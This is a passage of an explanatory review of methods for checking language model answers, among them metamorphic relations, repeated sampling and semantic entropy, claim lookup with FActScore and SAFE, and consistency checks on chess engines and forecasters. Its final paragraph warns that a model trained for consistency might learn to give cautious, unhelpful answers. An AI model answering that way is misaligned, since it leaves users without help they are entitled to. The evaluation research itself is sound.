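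Filtering can also reject good tests. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested small models trained to classify text. In one setting, they deleted the word that most influenced the model's verdict on a film review, and the verdict changed for 17.57 per cent of the altered reviews. Filtering out inputs that had changed meaning or read unnaturally cut this to 1.71 per cent. Human readers found the filter too strict, however, so some of the failures it removed may have been real. The correct label was unchanged for 179 of the 189 altered inputs that the meaning filter accepted, but also for 66 of the 108 it rejected. The filter could also be too lenient. It accepted "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" as having the same meaning as the original, which lacked "albeit terrible", with a score of 0.65 against a cut-off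 of 0.08.

In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) start from problems that exist both in English and as formulas of first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "not", "and", "all" and "some". Each of their 20 relations changes the formulas instead of altering the English directly. The change provably leaves the answer the same, and a language model translates the result back into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Given that Tweety is a bird, both versions imply that Tweety can fly. Substituting words can change the answer. "My car has four wheels" implies that I own a car, but "My vehicle has four wheels" does not.

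Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, violated these relations in 21 to 29 per cent of 3,091 test groups. Zhou and colleagues audited 360 of the violations and found five false alarms (1.4 per cent), four from bad translations and one from a misread output. The audit was less thorough than Cho and colleagues' reading, because GPT-5.4 screened the cases and people checked only the 54 it flagged. But even if all 54 had been false alarms, the share would have been 15 per cent, below the 38 per cent that Cho and colleagues found. The output format also helps prevent false alarms, because every answer is true, false or unknown and needs no similarity score.

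The improvement in missed errors is smaller. GPT-5.2 gave a wrong source answer in 26.7 per cent of groups. The relation exposed the error in 10.3 per cent of all groups, and in 16.4 per cent both answers were wrong and agreed. The check therefore caught 38 per cent of the wrong source answers, compared with 29 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini, 31 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 50 per cent for DeepSeek Reasoner and 27 per cent in Cho and colleagues' study. These relations also require a problem that translates faithfully into logic, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot to write.

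## Factual answers: repeated sampling and claim-by-claim lookup

Many questions that people ask a chatbot have a plain factual answer, such as where somebody was born or what a drug acts on. Researchers call a false statement in the reply a hallucination, though the word now covers almost any kind of error. Someone who does not know the answer can ask the model again to see whether the answer changes, or look the statement up in an outside source. Asking again works on any question, but it relies on the same model that may have made the mistake. Looking the statement up avoids that problem when a source covers it.

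### SelfCheckGPT: one answer against twenty

SelfCheckGPT uses a model's later answers as pseudo-oracles for its first. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that a model trained on plenty of text about a subject will keep stating the same facts, whereas invented details will differ from one answer to the next. Answers can differ because a model picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. The check has four steps:

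1. The model writes an answer at temperature 0, so that it keeps to the likeliest words.
2. It answers the same request 20 more times at temperature 1.
3. A language model compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the 20 samples and judges whether the sample supports it.
4. The sentence's score is the share of samples that do not support it, with an unclear judgment counting as half.

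A sentence that only 3 of the 20 samples support therefore scores 0.85, which suggests that the model made it up.

To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human readers judged 27 per cent of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33 per cent partly wrong and 40 per cent seriously wrong. The researchers then ranked the sentences by score and measured how well the ranking put the inaccurate ones first. A perfect ranking would get 100 and a random one 73, the percentage of inaccurate sentences. SelfCheckGPT got 93.4, and the best ranking by GPT-3's own word probabilities got 87.5.

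The passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one took 20 extra passages and 160 comparisons.

### Semantic entropy: grouping answers by meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, looked for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. When they asked a model about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D.

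Entropy measures how evenly probability spreads over the possible outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. A direct calculation on a model's answers would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes and so overstate the uncertainty. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the answers first:

1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A language model takes each answer in turn and judges whether it implies, and follows from, an answer already in a group. If both hold, the answer joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one.
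3. The share of answers in each group c gives an estimate of that meaning's probability, p(c).
4. The semantic entropy is SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), with the sum running over all groups.

Suppose that six of the ten answers name KRAS G12C, three name KRAS G12D and one names a different protein. Then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

The entropy is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If all ten named KRAS G12D, they would form one group with probability 1, and the entropy would be −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten identical correct answers would also give 0, so the score does not distinguish the two cases.

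A tester picks a cut-off and distrusts any answer whose question scores above it. This can raise false alarms. With a cut-off of 0.5, the tester would distrust the model on sotorasib even if its final answer was correct.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The five question sets covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Some questions came with passages, but the researchers withheld these because the models made too few errors to study when they had them.

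They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Entropy without the grouping step averaged 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true averaged 0.698.

The method also works on longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the text into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The average semantic entropy across a claim's questions identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

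The grouping step can separate answers that agree or merge answers that differ. One model dated the launch of a British digital television service to "1 October 1998" in two answers and to "1998" in another. The grouping step separated them, which caused a false alarm. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a shorter account by OATML, the Oxford group behind the paper, gives an example of merging. Asked what encephalitis inflames, a model answered "brain" and "central nervous system", and the grouping step treated these as the same answer. Merging different answers lowers the entropy and can hide an error. OATML estimates that the whole check takes about ten times as much computing as a single answer.

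### Wrong answers that do not change

In a University of Oxford (2024) announcement, Farquhar described the main limit of semantic entropy: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Such mistakes can come from training text that repeats a common misconception, or from faulty reasoning that the model applies every time.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and studied the confident answers, those whose token probabilities had a geometric mean of at least 0.95. For two of the models, they took 500 confident right answers and 500 confident wrong ones, asked each question ten more times and tested whether agreement among the samples separated right from wrong. The AUROC was 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

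About 68 per cent of Mistral's confident errors and 72 per cent of Qwen's were repeated on resampling. The correct answer appeared in only about 7 and 6 per cent of the new samples, respectively. In a separate test on a Llama model, Huang and colleagues set a vote among ten samples to keep at least 97 per cent of the confident right answers. The vote removed 22 of 324 confident errors.

Resampling missed almost all of these errors partly because the test selected confident answers. At temperature 1, a three-token answer with an average token probability of 0.95 has about an 86 per cent chance (0.95³) of being repeated word for word, whether it is right or wrong, so resampling produced little variation. Confident errors made up only 5 to 16 per cent of each model's wrong answers, and the result does not show how resampling performs on the rest.

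Huang and colleagues blame the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which multiplied confident errors by between 10 and 35 in their main comparison. The exact size of the increase is doubtful, because Qwen3-8B goes from 50 confident errors to 1,768 in one of their tables and from 92 to 924 in another. They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in raw models to 0.51 in assistants. But Farquhar and colleagues got their 0.79 with assistant versions too, so the training alone does not make semantic entropy useless. The lower figure probably reflects Huang and colleagues' focus on confident answers.

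One false statement can also lead to others, because a model chooses each word based on the text so far. A biography that wrongly places a chemist at Oxford may go on to name a college and supervisor there. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured this in long answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the largest.

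Semantic entropy gives a weaker signal on the follow-on errors, although Chakrabarti argues that detectors of this kind cannot detect them at all. Depending on the model, it averaged between 0.26 and 0.37 nats on the first false claim in a run and between 0.17 and 0.26 on the false claims directly after it, a drop of 28 to 34 per cent in every model. The drop matters because there were 10,900 follow-on errors and only 2,858 first ones. Chakrabarti left a direct comparison of detectors for later work, so these figures do not show how many follow-on errors a given cut-off would miss.

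Repeated sampling worked poorly on very small models in *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), which compared six detection methods on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.638. Semantic entropy tended to score correct answers higher than false ones, the reverse of what it should do. The share of false answers varied 37-fold across the three subject areas, so the pooled figures may partly reflect differences between subjects.

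Large models make stable errors too, as Zhang and colleagues found when they reworded finance questions. Asking a second model exposes some of them, but different models often make the same ones.

### Rewording, restating and negating

A tester can change the request instead of repeating it. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) made a version of GPT-3 begin its second answer with a phrase such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". The answer stayed the same in 83 to 90 per cent of cases when the first was right and in 33 to 48 per cent when it was wrong. Confident phrases worked about as well as doubtful ones.

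This check needs only one extra answer, and it caught many of GPT-3's errors. In one set of 1,000 questions, the model got about 345 right. Keeping only the answers that passed the "It must be" check would leave about 286 right answers and 215 wrong ones, reducing the share of wrong answers from 65 to 43 per cent.

MetaQA, from Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues' *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025), checks a model's answer by asking the model to judge altered versions of it. The method uses two relations: if an answer is true, every restatement of it is true and every negation of it is false. The model gives a one-sentence answer, then writes several restatements and negations. In separate requests, the same model judges whether each of these is true, replying "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure".

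A "No" to a restatement or a "Yes" to a negation counts 1, "Not Sure" counts ½, and the expected reply counts 0. MetaQA flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5. Suppose a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, then replies "No" to three of five restatements, "Yes" to one of five negations and "Not Sure" to two others. The average is (3 + 1 + 2 × ½) / 10 = 0.5, so MetaQA flags the answer.

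Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT on 1,582 questions. With GPT-4o, MetaQA caught 50 per cent of the wrong answers and SelfCheckGPT caught 31 per cent, averaged over three question sets. Of the answers MetaQA flagged as wrong, 70 per cent were in fact wrong, compared with 63 per cent for SelfCheckGPT.

Suppose GPT-4o gets 20 of 100 answers wrong. At these rates, MetaQA would flag about 14 answers, 10 of them wrong. About 12 per cent of the 86 answers it passed would still be wrong, compared with about 15 per cent of those SelfCheckGPT passed.

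The comparison may have been unfair to SelfCheckGPT. Yang and colleagues state that they ran all models at temperature 0.1, though they also mention 0.5 for SelfCheckGPT. Manakul and colleagues had sampled at 1.0. Lower temperatures make the samples more alike, and SelfCheckGPT can detect an error only if the samples differ.

MetaQA catches errors that the model rejects when given them as separate statements, but misses errors that the model accepts in every form. A model that consistently treats Sydney as the capital of Australia will accept all the restatements, reject all the negations and score 0. Finding this error requires an outside source, such as an atlas, because the model will answer further questions about Sydney the same way.

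### Splitting a text into claims and looking them up

A single sentence can be partly true, so a tester who wants to look things up first has to split the text. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for biographies:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. A search program finds relevant passages in Wikipedia.
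3. A language model judges whether the passages support each fact.
4. The score is the share of facts that have support.

Take the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905." It contains four claims: her birthplace, her year of birth, the prize and its date. Wikipedia supports the first three, but she won the prize in 1903, so the sentence scores 0.75.

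Min and colleagues found that the automatic method could estimate a model's overall score to within 2 percentage points of the human checkers' score. Its accuracy on individual facts could still be lower than 98 per cent, because false alarms and missed errors cancel out in an average.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, replaces Wikipedia with Google Search. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, for instance by replacing "she" with a name. It then drops claims that are irrelevant to the question, runs several searches for each remaining claim and judges whether the results support it.

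On about 16,000 claims, SAFE agreed with human annotators 72 per cent of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. If those 100 were typical, SAFE was wrong in 24 per cent of the disagreements, or about 7 per cent of all claims, plus any on which it and the annotators made the same mistake. SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human annotators.

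The share of supported claims rewards a model for writing very little. Wei and colleagues therefore combined it with a measure of how much the answer covers. If S claims have support, P is their share of all claims, and K is the number of facts a reader would like, then

R = min(S/K, 1) and F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).

With K = 64, an answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 has P = 0.8 and R = 0.25, so F₁ is 0.38. A longer answer with 60 supported claims out of 80 has a slightly lower P of 0.75, but its F₁ is 0.83.

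Manakul and colleagues compared lookup with repeated sampling. They replaced the 20 samples in SelfCheckGPT with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article and kept the rest of the method the same. The table shows how well each version ranked three kinds of sentence, on the same scale as before.

| Sentences to find | Random ranking | 20 samples from GPT-3 | One Wikipedia paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
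| All false sentences | 73.0 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| Seriously wrong sentences in passages that were not wholly invented | 29.7 | 53.2 | 65.3 |
| Accurate sentences | 27.0 | 67.1 | 73.1 |

The paragraph helped most in the second row, where true and false sentences appear together. Readers face the same mix with most current models, which seldom invent a whole biography. The paragraph also needed only one comparison per sentence instead of 20. But someone first had to find the right article, which is easy if the biography's subject has a Wikipedia page and impossible for most other people.

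By 2026 researchers could leave much of the work of checking claims to a model that searches the web. Chakrabarti used Claude with web search to label the claims in the long answers described above, including all 13,758 false ones. No person checked a sample of its labels. As indirect support for them, Chakrabarti offers a statistical marker computed from the models' word probabilities, without using the labels. The marker matched the labels with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, which is better than chance but too weak to establish how often Claude was wrong.

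### How lookup goes wrong

Splitting a text into claims can change its meaning. If a program turns "Had the merger gone through, the firm would have moved to Ohio" into "The firm moved to Ohio", the lookup will wrongly flag a correct sentence. Splitting can also hide an error. "The mayor resigned in May, after auditors found money missing" suggests that the mayor resigned because of the missing money. Separate lookups can confirm the resignation and the audit even if the mayor left because of illness.

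Reference answers can be incomplete or out of date. TruthfulQA, a widely used set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, comes with lists of correct answers. Yang and colleagues checked the lists against official and other sources and updated 238 entries. For example, the original list of cities that get more rain than Seattle left out Dallas and Chicago, so a program that relied on it would have marked both answers wrong.

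Lookup is most reliable for a short answer that names one thing. Huang and colleagues checked each model's answer against every name that Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists for the correct answer. Two annotators read 500 of the confident answers that this check had marked wrong and confirmed 493 as errors. The other seven were borderline or wrongly marked. For example, one model had given Churchill's birthplace as Woodstock, the town next to Blenheim Palace, and another had written "Khalil Gibran" for "Kahlil Gibran". The annotators read only answers marked wrong, so the audit measures false alarms but not missed errors.

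A lookup also needs a model that can read the evidence. In Cherif's comparison, a method that checks answers against retrieved text tended to rate wrong answers above correct ones on the small models, as semantic entropy did.

Some claims have no source at all, and a method that only sorts claims into supported and unsupported will count them as errors. Chakrabarti reports that sources supported 75 per cent of the claims Qwen3-32B made in answers to a set of general questions, but 37 per cent of its claims about people and things that users had mentioned in real chatbot conversations. The model probably knew less about the second group, but the sources probably covered it less well too, and we can't tell from the percentages how much each contributed to the gap.

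### Which claims can be looked up cheaply

A claim is easy to check externally if it states one stable fact about a named person, place, work or event, and a public source records that fact. Dates of birth, film directors and chemical formulas usually qualify. So does the existence of a court case, because courts publish their decisions.

Many of the confident errors that resampling misses belong to this group. More than half of the questions Huang and colleagues used were generated from Wikidata, so each of these had a recorded answer. Among them, confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. These subjects are obscure enough for a model to get wrong, but anyone can look up the answer on their Wikipedia pages.

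OATML suggests using semantic entropy to decide which questions need extra help. For claims with a public source, this saves some lookups but misses the errors that the model repeats consistently. Suppose a text contains 40 claims, 8 of them false, and the model's answers vary on 12 claims, including 5 of the false ones. Looking up only those 12 can find at most 5 errors. The other 3 are among the 28 claims on which the model's answers were consistent. Looking up every claim in a text costs about 20 cents, so there is little reason to skip those 28.

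Facts that change, such as who runs a company, take more work to check because the source must be recent. An old page will support an outdated answer. Claims about causes or importance take even more work. A search for why a bank failed will find several explanations, and someone with relevant knowledge has to read and weigh them.

When no accessible source covers a claim, the only check left is whether the model's answers agree with each other. A user might ask what two ministers agreed at an unrecorded meeting, or how a small family firm chose its name in 1920. If ten answers give ten different stories, at least nine are wrong or incomplete, and the user should not rely on any of them. If all ten give the same story, the model may have learned it from a document the user cannot find, or it may be repeating an invention.

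## Chess positions and forecasts: consistency where no one knows the answer

Some questions have a right answer that nobody knows. With best play, every chess position is won, drawn or lost, but for most positions nobody can work out which. An event forecast for 2035 will either happen or not, and nobody can look it up before then. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested AI judgments on such questions without using known correct answers.

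Their rule is a metamorphic relation in which a person can verify both the condition P on the inputs and the condition Q on the outputs, even if nobody knows the true answers. A model f is consistent if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning a football World Cup. It must then give the team at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win the cup without doing so. If it gives 40 per cent, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

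### A superhuman chess engine

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that plays far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). Fluri and colleagues used four checks that a chess beginner can follow:

- **Rotation and reflection.** Without pawns or castling, turning or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should not change.
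- **Swapping sides.** If White and Black exchange positions and the other player is to move, the rating should stay the same.
- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it.
- **Recommended move.** The rating should hardly change after the move that the engine itself considers best.

The table shows how often the ratings differed by more than a given amount.

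| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Swapping sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

Large errors were rare. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. The rates for rotation and reflection are high partly because each test recorded the largest difference across seven altered boards, and the positions were artificial.

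Letting Leela examine eight times as many continuations cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly varied the positions on which Leela was least consistent. It found differences above 0.75 in 0.08 to 0.2 per cent of positions, compared with 0.01 per cent in a random search. Random testing can therefore make a strong system look safer than it is against someone who looks for its weak points.

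The engine Stockfish also failed all four checks. Some of its inconsistency comes from stopping the search early. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a replication of a similar study in which Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched deeper. For every position, the differences disappeared beyond some depth.

Hu and colleagues gave six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model gave both versions ratings within three pawns of each other in only 10.6 per cent of the pairs. The models often wrongly declared the rotated positions illegal.

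### GPT-4's forecasts

Fluri and colleagues next asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast future events. The forecast probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, and rewording a question should not change the forecast. If a quantity can move only one way, forecasts for successive dates should respect that. For example, the predicted men's 100-metre world record should not be slower for 2036 than for 2032. Forecasts of two events A and B should also satisfy Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A), because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen.

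The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong above 0.2.

| Share of strong violations | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Chance variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations, judging by a test that asked the model the same question four times. The rows are hard to compare because each check has its own scale. The negation score is how far the sum of the two probabilities is from 1. The Bayes' rule score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so products that differ by only 0.04 reach the 0.2 limit. This scale may partly explain GPT-4's poor result on Bayes' rule.

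Instructing GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together cut its strong negation violations to 2.9 per cent. Other kinds of consistency did not improve, and violations on reworded questions rose to 17.3 per cent.

### Bail decisions

People often disagree about whether a defendant should get bail, and if the court refuses it, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. But most would agree that a longer criminal record should not improve the defendant's chances. Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 real suspects and made ten altered versions of each by changing the number of earlier crimes or switching the current charge between a misdemeanour and a felony, the more serious charge. In 78 cases, or 5 per cent, GPT-3.5 refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one.

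As with relations between taxpayers, failing the test proves that the model made an error but doesn't show the right decision for either record, and a model that refused everyone would pass.

In a related test, a smaller model predicted whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily changed half of its "no violation" predictions.

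### Measuring inconsistency as a trader's profit

To measure every kind of inconsistency on one scale, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues treated the forecaster's probabilities as prices and calculated how much a trader could be sure of earning from them (*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, 2024). They call this amount the arbitrage metric.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5. Priced at those probabilities, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs $0.60, and one that pays $1 if it does not costs $0.50. A trader sells both for $1.10. Exactly one contract will pay out, so the trader pays $1 and keeps $0.10 whatever happens. If the two prices added up to less than $1, the trader would buy both instead.

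This kind of riskless bet is called a Dutch book. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a trader can find no such bet exactly when the stated probabilities all fit a single probability distribution. Searching for a guaranteed profit therefore checks the stated probabilities against every rule of probability that applies to the chosen events.

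With fixed prices, the trader could repeat the bet and earn any amount. Paleka and colleagues therefore let each price move as the trader buys or sells. Moving a price from p to p′ earns the trader ln p′ − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it does not. For a forecast a of an event and b of its negation, the largest guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

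With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, V is −2 ln(0.5477 + 0.4472) ≈ 0.010. The trader earns this amount by moving the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is 0.01 or more. The forecasts 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90, which is also 0.10 away from 1, but their V is 0.057, because an error of a few percentage points matters more when a forecast is close to certainty.

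### Generating related questions

Paleka and colleagues collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 more from news articles. All were about events after the models' training data ended, and all had known outcomes by the time of the study, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as consistency.

GPT-4o turned these into groups of logically related questions. For example, given "Will the United States pass a law on AI in energy management before 2028?" and "Will Canada adopt a national AI policy before 2028?", it would write a question asking whether both will happen. A model scored possible combinations for relevance, to avoid absurd ones such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. In a separate step, a model rejected groups whose questions lacked the intended logical relation. Any faulty group that got through could cause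 a false alarm.

The forecaster answered each question separately. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58 per cent of the question groups from forecasting sites and 52 per cent of those from news.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25.

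Paleka and colleagues compared eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and left out any that scored worse than 0.25. The table shows the correlation between each forecaster's arbitrage score and its Brier score. A value near 1 means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate, and a value near 0 means that the check is of little use for judging accuracy.

| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | Forecasting sites | News |
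|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | Two versions of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
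| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All checks together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. The "and-or", "or" and expected evidence checks hardly predicted it. The negation check's relation to accuracy changed direction between the sets. A second measure of inconsistency, based on standard deviations instead of profits, gave overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

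These correlations are across forecasters, so they help someone choose a forecaster but do not identify which of its forecasts are wrong. Part of the relation comes from general ability. The models' error rates on college-level exam questions unrelated to forecasting correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for the combined arbitrage score.

### Adjusting forecasts until they agree

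If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, making their forecasts consistent might make the forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that generates related questions, asks GPT-4o-mini to forecast each one, and replaces the original forecast with the price a trader would move it to. In the example above, 0.6 becomes about 0.55. The program can repeat this on the adjusted forecasts.

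The forecasts became more consistent on whichever check the program used. They did not become reliably more accurate, or more consistent on other checks.

This is surprising at first, because a theorem guarantees an improvement. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a version in which moving inconsistent probabilities to the nearest consistent ones lowers their total squared error whatever happens. For the earlier pair, 0.6 and 0.5, the nearest consistent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. If the event happens, the total falls from 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 to 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405. If it does not, the total falls from 0.61 to 0.605.

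The guaranteed gain is just 0.005 and applies to the two forecasts together. ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of them, and changing that forecast from 0.6 to 0.55 makes it worse if the event happens.

Dragonevskiy tried a similar adjustment on a small model's answers about known facts. Reconciling statements with their negations raised accuracy from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent, but reconciling two wordings of the same statement lowered it from 50.0 to 46.8 per cent.

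### Answering 0.5 to everything

A forecaster who knows nothing can pass seven of the ten checks in the table by answering 0.5 to every question. The negation check, for example, passes because the answers for an event and its negation add up to 1. The same strategy fails "but" and the two conditional checks. The conditional check requires "A and B" to have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the forecaster answers 0.5. On the news questions, these three checks had the strongest correlations with accuracy, so a tester should prefer checks that an uninformative forecaster cannot pass.

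No set of consistency checks can exclude every bad forecaster. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of someone who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent. This person's forecasts are absurd, but they all fit one probability distribution, so they pass every consistency check. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, writes that a pass means only "not refuted".

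A consistency violation proves that something is wrong, because no single probability distribution fits the forecasts. But the forecaster may still be well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose it rains on half of all days. When asked whether it will rain, a forecaster always answers 0 or 1 and is always right. When asked whether it will be dry, it always answers 0.5. Both sets of answers match the actual frequencies, but each day's two probabilities add up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. The error is that the forecaster's answer about dry weather ignores what it evidently knows about rain.

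Kato calculates how much miscalibration can be proven from a model's answers alone. The test covered four models that assign probabilities to possible labels for a text, such as its topic. For seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, Kato proved a minimum for the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency. These minimums ranged from 0.029 to 0.194, and the true gaps may be much larger.

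### Current models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on stock prices. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events, such as the next day's return falling in a certain range. They asked each question in a separate session. They then calculated the trader's guaranteed profit per dollar staked, at fixed prices. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 yield a profit of 0.05 per dollar, because the trader stakes half a dollar on each contract.

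All 15 models were inconsistent on average, with average profits ranging from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. In one of its worst cases, GPT-OSS gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of 0.7833. The method also works for forecasts whose accuracy will remain unknown for years. For a single day's return ten years ahead, GPT-OSS's average profit was 0.008.

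More consistent models were again more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because the Brier scores lay between 0.197 and 0.216 and most differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance. Some models' training data may also have included the actual prices.

Small changes to the request had large effects on GPT-OSS. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made its forecasts significantly less consistent, and some other irrelevant remarks raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Random variation did not cause this, because 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. When the model received all 14 questions in one request, the inconsistency almost disappeared.

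That last result may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports a more favourable finding. It found that most models handle related markets well, and describes their logical consistency as "already reliable and largely mature". A model that sees related outcomes together can make their probabilities add up, but this doesn't help users who ask about the outcomes on different days.

### Training models to be consistent

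Training a model to forecast better can also make it more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on forecasting questions with known outcomes, without rewarding consistency. Its arbitrage violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks fell by 15 per cent overall, though it did worse on negation.

Training models to be consistent is riskier. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend it as a general remedy for contradictory answers, but warn that a model may learn to avoid contradictions by giving cautious, unhelpful answers. They therefore want to combine it with training that rewards useful answers.

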